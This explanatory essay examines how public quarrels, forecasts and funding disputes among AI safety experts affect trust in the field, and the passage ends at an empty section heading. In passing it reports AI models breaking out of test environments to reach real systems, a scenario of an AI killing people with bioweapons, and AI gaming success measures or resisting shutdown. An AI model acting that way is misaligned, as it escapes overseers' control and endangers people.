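# How public disputes among AI safety experts affect trust in the field

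## Who are the AI safety experts, and what does it mean to trust a field?

AI safety is the research and policy field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. People in the field advise governments, test new models for dangerous abilities, study how the models work and warn the public about possible dangers. They also disagree with one another, often online and sometimes rudely, and a few of them make forecasts with great confidence. Some of their colleagues fear that outsiders who see a bad forecast or an ugly quarrel will think less of everybody in the field, including people who were not involved. It is hard to find out whether this happens without first settling who the experts are and what it means to trust them.

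### The people who speak for the field

The field began outside mainstream computer science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether humanity would survive the arrival of machines with general, human-level ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of success its designers gave it.

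The boundaries of the field are still disputed. The simplest definition of AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this definition fits poorly with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk. Under it, someone who studies biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as someone who studies runaway superintelligence. Outsiders who lose trust in "AI safety" may be thinking of either kind of researcher, or both.

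University researchers have the most conventional standing. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT. They hold very different views on how likely a catastrophe is. But in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Montreal professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety work as "very fringe".

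Staff at the AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see the newest models most closely but are the least free to describe them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there closely review draft papers, and that most of their comments are about appearances rather than rigour. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the companies' models, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do similar work. Advocacy groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for limits on AI development.

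Other people owe their standing to what they have written online. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew many of today's prominent researchers into the subject with his essays and a long Harry Potter fan fiction. Much of the field's discussion still takes place on LessWrong, a public forum, and on its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Newcomers join the Alignment Forum by winning the trust of existing members, and a professional job in the subject is not enough to get in.

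People move easily between these groups. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The groups are also connected through funding. Many of the field's funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups preparing for advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

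Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, write that ideas spread in the AI safety community through career advice, web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites their study for the claims that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group has an outsized influence on policy.

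AI safety experts share funders, forums and former employers, so outsiders have some reason to treat them as one body. But no institution can speak for the field or discipline its members the way a medical regulator can strike off a doctor. A researcher who dislikes a colleague's conduct can do little except say so, often in public, which may look to outsiders like another quarrel.

### What the public can tell apart

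Few members of the public can draw these distinctions. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* describes the US public as unable to name any living scientist. The heads of AI companies are better known, but not by as much as people in the industry might suppose. In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 US adults about technology executives. It found that 31% were not familiar with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026), and 50% were not familiar with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). Researchers at METR and regular authors on LessWrong are presumably far less well known.

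The evidence that people lump the groups together is nonetheless indirect, because the surveys don't separate them either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Americans about "scientists studying AI". Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, also treated AI scientists as a single category. A respondent could have pictured a safety researcher, an engineer building the models that safety researchers worry about, or a company executive such as Sam Altman. Respondents rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, but these ratings don't show how they view AI safety in particular.

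Expertise in AI is different from expertise in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The paper suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing its literature than from rejecting its premises. That is possible, but the evidence is a correlation, which could also arise because people who already find the subject convincing are more likely to read about it.

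### Four terms from the disputes

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would include a future in which people survive but can never again govern themselves.

**p(doom)** is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People who quote a figure often don't say what period it covers or which outcomes it includes, so two experts who give 10% and 30% may disagree less, or more, than they seem to.

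An **AI timeline** is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters spread their probabilities over many years. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AI reaching a given level by 2035 also sees a 50% chance that it will happen later or never, which a headline with a single date leaves out.

**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of fifty events, about forty should occur. If only twenty-five do, the forecaster is overconfident. A single miss at 80% is very weak evidence of overconfidence. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because there is no run of similar catastrophes to count, so readers can judge an expert's calibration only from predictions about nearer and smaller events.

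### How social scientists measure trust

The most useful account of trust for this subject comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party. A legislator trusts an evaluator in this sense when she bases her vote on a model evaluation she cannot check herself.

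That willingness depends on judgements of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a person may deserve trust on interpretability research but not on economic policy. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the person trusting finds acceptable, and it is judged partly by whether their past conduct has been consistent and their actions match their words. Mayer and colleagues also include a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and matters most when nothing is yet known about the other party.

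Judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and doubt about any one of them may be enough to undermine trust. A failed forecast first casts doubt on the forecaster's ability, and also on their integrity if they won't admit the mistake. An insult gives its target, and perhaps onlookers, a reason to doubt the speaker's benevolence. A salary from an AI company may cast doubt on an expert's motives but not their ability. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have had time to learn whether the other party means well. Most of the public never gets past that stage with any scientist, so integrity may matter a good deal to public trust in AI safety experts.

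The model is difficult to apply to a field because Mayer and colleagues built it for one identifiable party trusting another inside an organisation. They warned that being vague about who is trusting whom leads researchers to shift from one level of analysis to another, which is an easy mistake to make when discussing "trust in AI safety".

The Annenberg researchers start instead with scientists as a group. In *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation model*, Ophir, Walter and colleagues (2023) asked 1,154 US adults 13 questions and tested whether the answers clustered as expected. They found support for five factors, which together explained about 41% of the variation in support for raising federal science funding. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions* groups the questions as follows.

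| Factor | What respondents judge |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share the respondent's values |
| Prudence | Whether scientists feel superior to others, whether science creates unintended consequences, and whether scientists cut corners to get grants and publish |
| Lack of bias | Whether scientists give the public unbiased conclusions and overcome their human and political biases |
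| Self-correction | How often the scientific community acts against fraud, peer review catches mistakes and scientists take responsibility for their errors |
| Benefit | Whether recent findings by US scientists have helped the country and people like the respondent |

This list includes things that ability, benevolence and integrity leave implicit. An expert who sneers at doubters may score badly on the question about feeling superior, and one who quietly drops a failed prediction may score badly on the question about taking responsibility. The question about peer review fits AI safety less well, because researchers publish much of their work as preprints or forum posts, where any checking happens in the comments.

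### A person, a field and a claim

Trust in an expert, trust in the expert's field and belief in the expert's claims are different things, and survey researchers now ask about them separately. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) point out in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* that someone may trust a scientific expert without trusting science generally, or the reverse. In their experiments, participants read short news articles and, after each one, separately rated the scientist's trustworthiness and the claim's believability.

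Rekker (2025), in *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, made a similar comparison for fields. In ten European countries, 5,306 people rated their trust in six disciplines and in one statement made by scientists from each. The correlation between trust in a field and trust in its statement (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was .50 for environmental science and human-caused climate change, .24 for agricultural science and the safety of genetically modified crops, and only .13 for economics and a statement about taxing the rich. Most economists would dispute the tax statement as the survey worded it, so the .13 probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, trust in each of the six fields correlated more strongly with trust in science as a whole (.54 to .65) than with trust in the field's own statement. Rekker measured each attitude only once, so the study shows that these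 attitudes can differ in one person at one time, but not what happens to the others when one falls.

Suppose a researcher called Keller announces on television that an AI system will certainly disable a national power grid by December, and calls those who doubt it fools. December passes without incident, and a legislator who had relied on Keller stops taking his calls. She still consults the evaluators who advise her committee, because their reports have held up. She also still believes that AI could one day escape human control, because she never based that belief on Keller's word. She no longer trusts Keller, but her trust in the field and her belief in the claim have not changed. Both might have weakened if Keller had been the only AI safety expert she had ever heard of.

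### Two claims that can be tested

People who worry about public disputes fear both that experts who show overconfidence or hostility will lose the trust of those who see it and that this will reduce trust in colleagues who took no part.

A survey experiment can test whether a combative tone reduces trust in the speaker and whether any loss spreads to the field. Researchers randomly assign readers to a measured or a combative version of the same argument, then ask how much they trust the speaker, another named researcher and the field. The speaker might lose no trust, since some audiences take confidence for competence and bluntness for honesty. If the speaker does lose trust, readers may blame only that person. The experiment has to vary tone separately from substance, because hostility usually accompanies substantive disagreement and people notice overconfidence mostly when it ends in error.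 If tone and substance change together, researchers can't tell which one reduced trust.

Even a clear finding that trust fell would not show whether it should have fallen. Trust is the audience's attitude, while trustworthiness depends on the experts and their work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Paper Offers Framework for Assessing Trustworthiness of Scientific Research* (2026) summarises a framework, published that February, for judging findings by criteria such as whether outsiders can evaluate them and have done so, whether the research controls bias, and whether the evidence justifies the claims. The framework's authors concede that trustworthy findings may not be enough to earn trust. Trust can also be too high, and *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that neither liberals' nor conservatives' trust in science corresponds to how trustworthy science is.

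In AI safety, losing trust in one expert because of another can be justified or mistaken. If a failed forecast leads people to examine methods that the forecaster's colleagues also use, and the methods turn out to be weak, people are right to trust those colleagues less. But it is a mistake to trust an evaluator less because a stranger was rude on television, since that is not evidence about the evaluator's work.

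## What have AI safety experts and their critics fought about in public?

For years AI safety researchers argued mostly with one another, on forums and at workshops. Their arguments reached newspapers and television in 2023, and a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought them to an audience of more than 100 million. These disputes have been about AI itself, how people talk about it, and who funds the people talking.

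### The quarrels of 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for an immediate moratorium on developing more powerful systems. No moratorium followed. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) notes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into the technology.

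Yudkowsky shared the signatories' fear but thought a six-month pause was too little to ask for. In an article for *Time* that month, he argued that building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres.

In May, many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Severin Field quotes it in full in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The statement proposes no policy, so people could sign it without agreeing on a pause.

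The most eminent researchers disagreed too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI's dangers and put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year. LeCun believes the chance is effectively zero. Because all three won the same prize for the same work, an outsider can't use their credentials to decide whom to believe.

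Other researchers objected that extinction was the wrong subject and worried more about what AI already does to privacy, labour rights and people who face discrimination. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven described vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look more capable and their ordinary harms look smaller. Both critics assume that attention to extinction draws attention away from other problems, which is plausible, but neither measures it. Both camps belong to the field under the broadest definition of AI safety, and each thinks the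 other is harming it.

### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, again argued for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that the *New York Times* reviewer dismissed the book as something like Scientology.

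Marcus reviewed the book himself for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and was kinder. He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and he valued the book as a call to take the risks seriously. But he found its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he argues, someone still has to explain how that would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. Someone could accept most of the book's worries about control and still make this objection.

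Early in 2026 Marcus made a broader complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Marcus argued that people who said it was imminent had given free publicity to the companies they wanted to slow down, and had helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He also feared a "boy-who-cried wolf" problem, in which the public stops listening before the real danger comes. His argument is close to the worry that a few people's claims damage everyone's credibility, but he relied on his own impressions and cited no measurements of trust.

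In the same post, he approvingly quoted the essayist Casey Mock, who compared the doomers' way of thinking to "erotic Harry Potter fan fiction". Readers had to get past that insult to find Mock's argument, which was that the doomers treat politicians as game pieces that respond sensibly to reasons.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

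Much of Coxon's seven-post thread was about his colleagues. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He said many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon objected that a private company should not be taking such a gamble. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. His complaint about the companies' safety work, as Stanciuc (2026) puts it in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that it could not withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake.

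The public was ready to listen to the thread. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

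Coxon's former colleagues backed him. About 80 minutes after his first post, on 8 September California time, Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the company, also sided with Coxon on most points, paddo reports, but then published a plan to keep building. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

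Hubinger's post gave no reasoning for the figure, and its cheerfulness struck some readers as much as the number did. Wennerberg thought Hubinger had reported the possible end of humanity like "a fun little factoid". In November, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote that he saw perhaps a 20% chance of misaligned AI upending people's lives within a year. Wennerberg felt that Shlegeris had obscured the threat with dry qualifiers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's refers to everyone dying within ten years, while Shlegeris's covers death, enslavement and the collateral damage of wars or released bioweapons within one year.

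Marcus responded on 10 September, after Coxon told the television host Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. He began by defending Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic, called him entry-level and portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus believed Coxon about the state of mind inside the companies and agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris. But he did not accept that technical staff have broad expertise in how the world works, so he saw little reason to share their belief in extinction.

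The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also complained that journalists had assumed the people who make the technology must know best. But he called Coxon a "junior researcher" and suggested that Coxon and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". Marcus, by contrast, thought "entry-level" was an absurd description of Coxon, and Stanciuc called Hubinger a serving executive. Ordinary readers have little chance of judging how much weight to give the two men's word if professional writers can't agree on how senior they are.

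### The charge of a coordinated campaign

On 9 September the researcher Parker Thayer wrote that Coxon's thread looked like "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out Thayer's case, though it dates the thread a day early. Thayer found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had amplified the thread in its first minutes, when the platform's algorithm is most sensitive. He said their organisations shared funders with the AI companies. He named Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly finances. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the thread appeared so close to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

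Elon Musk agreed that night. He wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long ago and that Coxon's thread only set it off. Musk owns a competing AI company. He also signed the pause letter in 2023.

Thayer was right that the field has few funders and that some of them hold shares in Anthropic, but the rest of his evidence is weak. People who worry about AI would be the first to share a post like Coxon's even if nobody asked them to, and a politician promoting a bill will use a news story that helps it. Nothing he found shows that anyone arranged the resignation.

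The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made a more careful version of the accusation. He argued that Coxon had feared AI and belonged to the effective-altruist network before he joined either company, and had chosen his timing with the network's help. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear was sincere and his technical ability real, and noted that by the usual account Coxon had left two months before his equity vested. If Goertzel is right, readers were mistaken to see the thread as the story of an engineer whose work had frightened him into changing his mind. But Hubinger and Amodei largely confirmed Coxon's description of what people at Anthropic believe, so that description does not depend on his biography.

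For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine were circulating before September, and each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

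Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-affiliated political group Leading The Future, the anti-regulation group Alliance For The Future, and the White House. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's line that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Johnston found that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including a few on the left who see safety fears as company hype.

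The study is good evidence that industry insiders amplified the backlash, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he can't tell from his data what share of the hostility came from them. People acting independently would also be likely to post more after the biggest AI story of the year. He also didn't run the same analysis on accounts that supported Coxon, although he writes that groups warning about AI are numerous and well funded too.

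Criticism of METR, the independent evaluator, was another of the nine lines of attack, although METR had no part in Coxon's resignation. Johnston suspects that critics turned to it because of an essay about slowing AI development by Amodei, whose company's models METR tests. Johnston counted attacks on METR, but nobody knows whether readers came to trust it less, so his counts don't prove that distrust spread to METR.

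### Are the warnings marketing?

Musk's "psy op" accusation resembles several older ones. The simplest is that a company that says its product could kill everyone is boasting about how powerful the product is. Another is that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. Alexander says the most popular is regulatory capture, in which frightened governments pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, made that case in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025). He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly, and that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors.

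On 15 October Alexander replied that all these stories are "clearly false". He argued that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as those with one. His examples include Bengio, Hinton (though he worked at Google until 2023) and people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though refusing might have cost him $2 million in equity.

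Individual cases can't establish that one group is "just as worried" as another, but Field's survey offers a rough check. Respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People working in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, so industry staff were, if anything, less worried. However, only about 18 of Field's 111 respondents worked in industry, and few of them are likely to write their company's press releases.

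Alexander's evidence about company leaders is more persuasive. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the dangers of superintelligence, which fills a 62-page transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. His fear can't have started as advertising, because he had no product to sell when he first expressed it.

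Serazio accepts that the risks may be real but argues that warnings about them help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Investors have put money into AI as the most powerful technology in history, and a warning that it could end the human species makes it sound that powerful. Proving that the people who give these warnings are sincere would not refute Serazio, because his claim is about the warnings' effect, not the motive behind them. Sincerity doesn't rule out regulatory capture either, since an executive can sincerely fear AI and still lobby for rules that happen to hurt competitors.

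There is little evidence about the effects of these warnings. Marcus writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time somebody predicts extinction, but he gives no figures, and investment has risen for many other reasons. After Coxon's thread, members of Congress demanded new restrictions and Sanders proposed a ban, which a sales campaign would be unlikely to want. Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy. The charge that the people giving the warnings are lying is therefore badly supported, but whether their warnings have helped the companies is still an open question.

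People who are not worried about AI can also be suspected of having financial motives. Alexander mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, but this is no better an argument against LeCun's views than Moskovitz's shares are against Coxon's.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of the field for years, wrote in 2023 that discussions of AI's existential threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and other sources of knowledge. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reposted the remarks, calling them harsh but mostly agreeing with them. Pinker also said that the community shared a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements.

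On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of making personal attacks, or boosting others who made them, such as claims that people fear AI because they are male or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

Pinker declined on 26 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He said he had never criticised Alexander or disagreed with him in public. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and argued that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. The distinction is sound, but his 2023 remark about habits and membership was aimed at a group of people.

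Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it to Pinker on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. The letter addresses Pinker's arguments first and then his honour.

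Pinker and Alexander disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker holds that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He therefore rejects the picture of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the one before, and that nobody has a good reason to expect this to stop just short of human ability. He added that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together in people, other animals and AI models, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets. He also quoted doubts about AI progress that Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Alexander's reply is strong on whether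 AI will overtake people, but the link between abilities doesn't settle whether a more intelligent system would want to harm anyone.

Pinker published a long rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November 2026. Its first heading was "Really? Really?", and it opened with a scene from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander wrote that scenario with the AI Futures Project and has put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker pointed out that 2027, the year the scenario's authors considered most likely, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median estimates were later.

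In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) found "more evasion than quarrel" between Alexander and Pinker. She wrote that both men think AI is dangerous and would regulate it without banning it. This slightly overstates their agreement, since Alexander supports a worldwide pause. But she was right that they agreed on a good deal, even though they exchanged words like "preposterous" and "dishonorable".

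Before Pinker's rejoinder appeared, Alexander was also in a dispute with an ally, Zvi Mowshowitz. Alexander had criticised campaigners who focus on a strategy he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which employees leave the labs and sound the alarm without waiting for a general agreement. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 2 November that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thought many of Alexander's arguments were poor by Alexander's own standards, but wrote that their practical differences were smaller than they might appear.

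### What experts believe when nobody is shouting

Field sorted the opinions of 111 experts into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Those in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to protect itself and gain control. Reading a short article on AI risk barely changed either group's views, whether the article was measured or dramatic.

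Field also found more agreement than the public quarrels suggest. Some 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must think both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that the risks are overstated. That is a reasonable position, but it rarely makes the news. The survey was small. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers from a single fellowship programme.

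In a larger survey in 2024, the organisation AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, as Alexander reports. If those answers are representative, Hubinger's estimate is not extreme among AI researchers, although it covers only extinction and only the next ten years.

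The researchers who answer these surveys may not be representative. When AI Impacts published its previous survey, of 2,778 researchers, half of whom put the risk at 5% or more, Scientific American collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer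 because they get less email. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist organisations.

Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that at least one survey should ask experts about extinction, and that she had written at length on the arguments against expecting it. She and her colleagues had also invited more people than in earlier years, about 20,000 researchers, but only roughly 14% responded. The critics were discussing the earlier survey, but the later one used the same wording about extinction and disempowerment. It is safe to conclude that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but the exact percentages are much less reliable. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully before choosing one.

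### Substance, tone and motive

Most of these disputes mixed disagreement about AI with complaints about manners or money.

| Dispute | Substance | Tone | Motives or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and *Time* article | How long to stop, and how to enforce it | | |
| Hinton and Bengio against LeCun | How likely extinction is | | LeCun's company |
| Present harms against extinction | Which harms come first | | Extinction as a "smokescreen"; effective altruist money |
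| The 2025 book | How AI could kill everyone | Comparison with Scientology | |
| Coxon and Hubinger | Whether the labs are reckless; whether extinction is plausible | Hubinger's cheerfulness | Thayer's "PR operation"; Johnston's industry-backed backlash |
| Marketing charge | Whether warnings enrich the companies | | Whether the warners are sincere |
| Pinker against Alexander | What intelligence is | "Preposterous", "dishonorable" | |
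| Mowshowitz against Alexander | Whether staff should quit without waiting for others | Quality of Alexander's rhetoric | |

Only Wennerberg objected to tone alone. He declined to judge whether the predictions were true and complained only about how Hubinger and Shlegeris had expressed them. Everyone else who disliked an opponent's manner also thought the opponent was wrong, so these episodes can't show whether a reader would hold an expert's manner or perceived mistakes against them.

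The accusations about money affect the most people outside the disputes. Marcus's objection to the 2025 book applies to anyone who relies on the book's argument. Thayer's objection applies to everyone whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including researchers who have never posted about extinction. None of them can answer it by being polite or making better forecasts.

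## Which predictions about AI have failed, and on which side?

Critics accuse AI safety experts of raising false alarms. Anyone can check a prediction that names an event and a date, but few of the field's best-known warnings name both. The pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and Yudkowsky's *Time* article, all from 2023, describe a danger without saying when it will arrive, so nobody can yet call them wrong. The accusation therefore depends on a smaller number of dated claims, and some of the ones critics quote most often were not about extinction.

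### GPT-2, radiologists and computer code

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It also wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

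When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it said that misuse was possible and admitted its doubts. It released the model within nine months. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still use about GPT-2, came from headlines. OpenAI was probably too cautious about a model that looks weak today, but it did not predict a disaster.

Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed much more clearly. He told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods are now over. AI matches specialists at some narrow image-reading tasks, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and many can't find enough. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly,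 had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton made the remark seven years before he began warning about AI's dangers, but it still bears on his forecasts today. He seems to have assumed that a machine that could do a job's central task would soon be able to do the whole job. Forecasters with short AI timelines could be making the same mistake.

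Dario Amodei made a similar error in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin cited Anthropic's figure that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Amodei missed his deadline even at Anthropic, the company he runs, though he was much closer on the trend than on the date.

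### AI 2027 and its revisions

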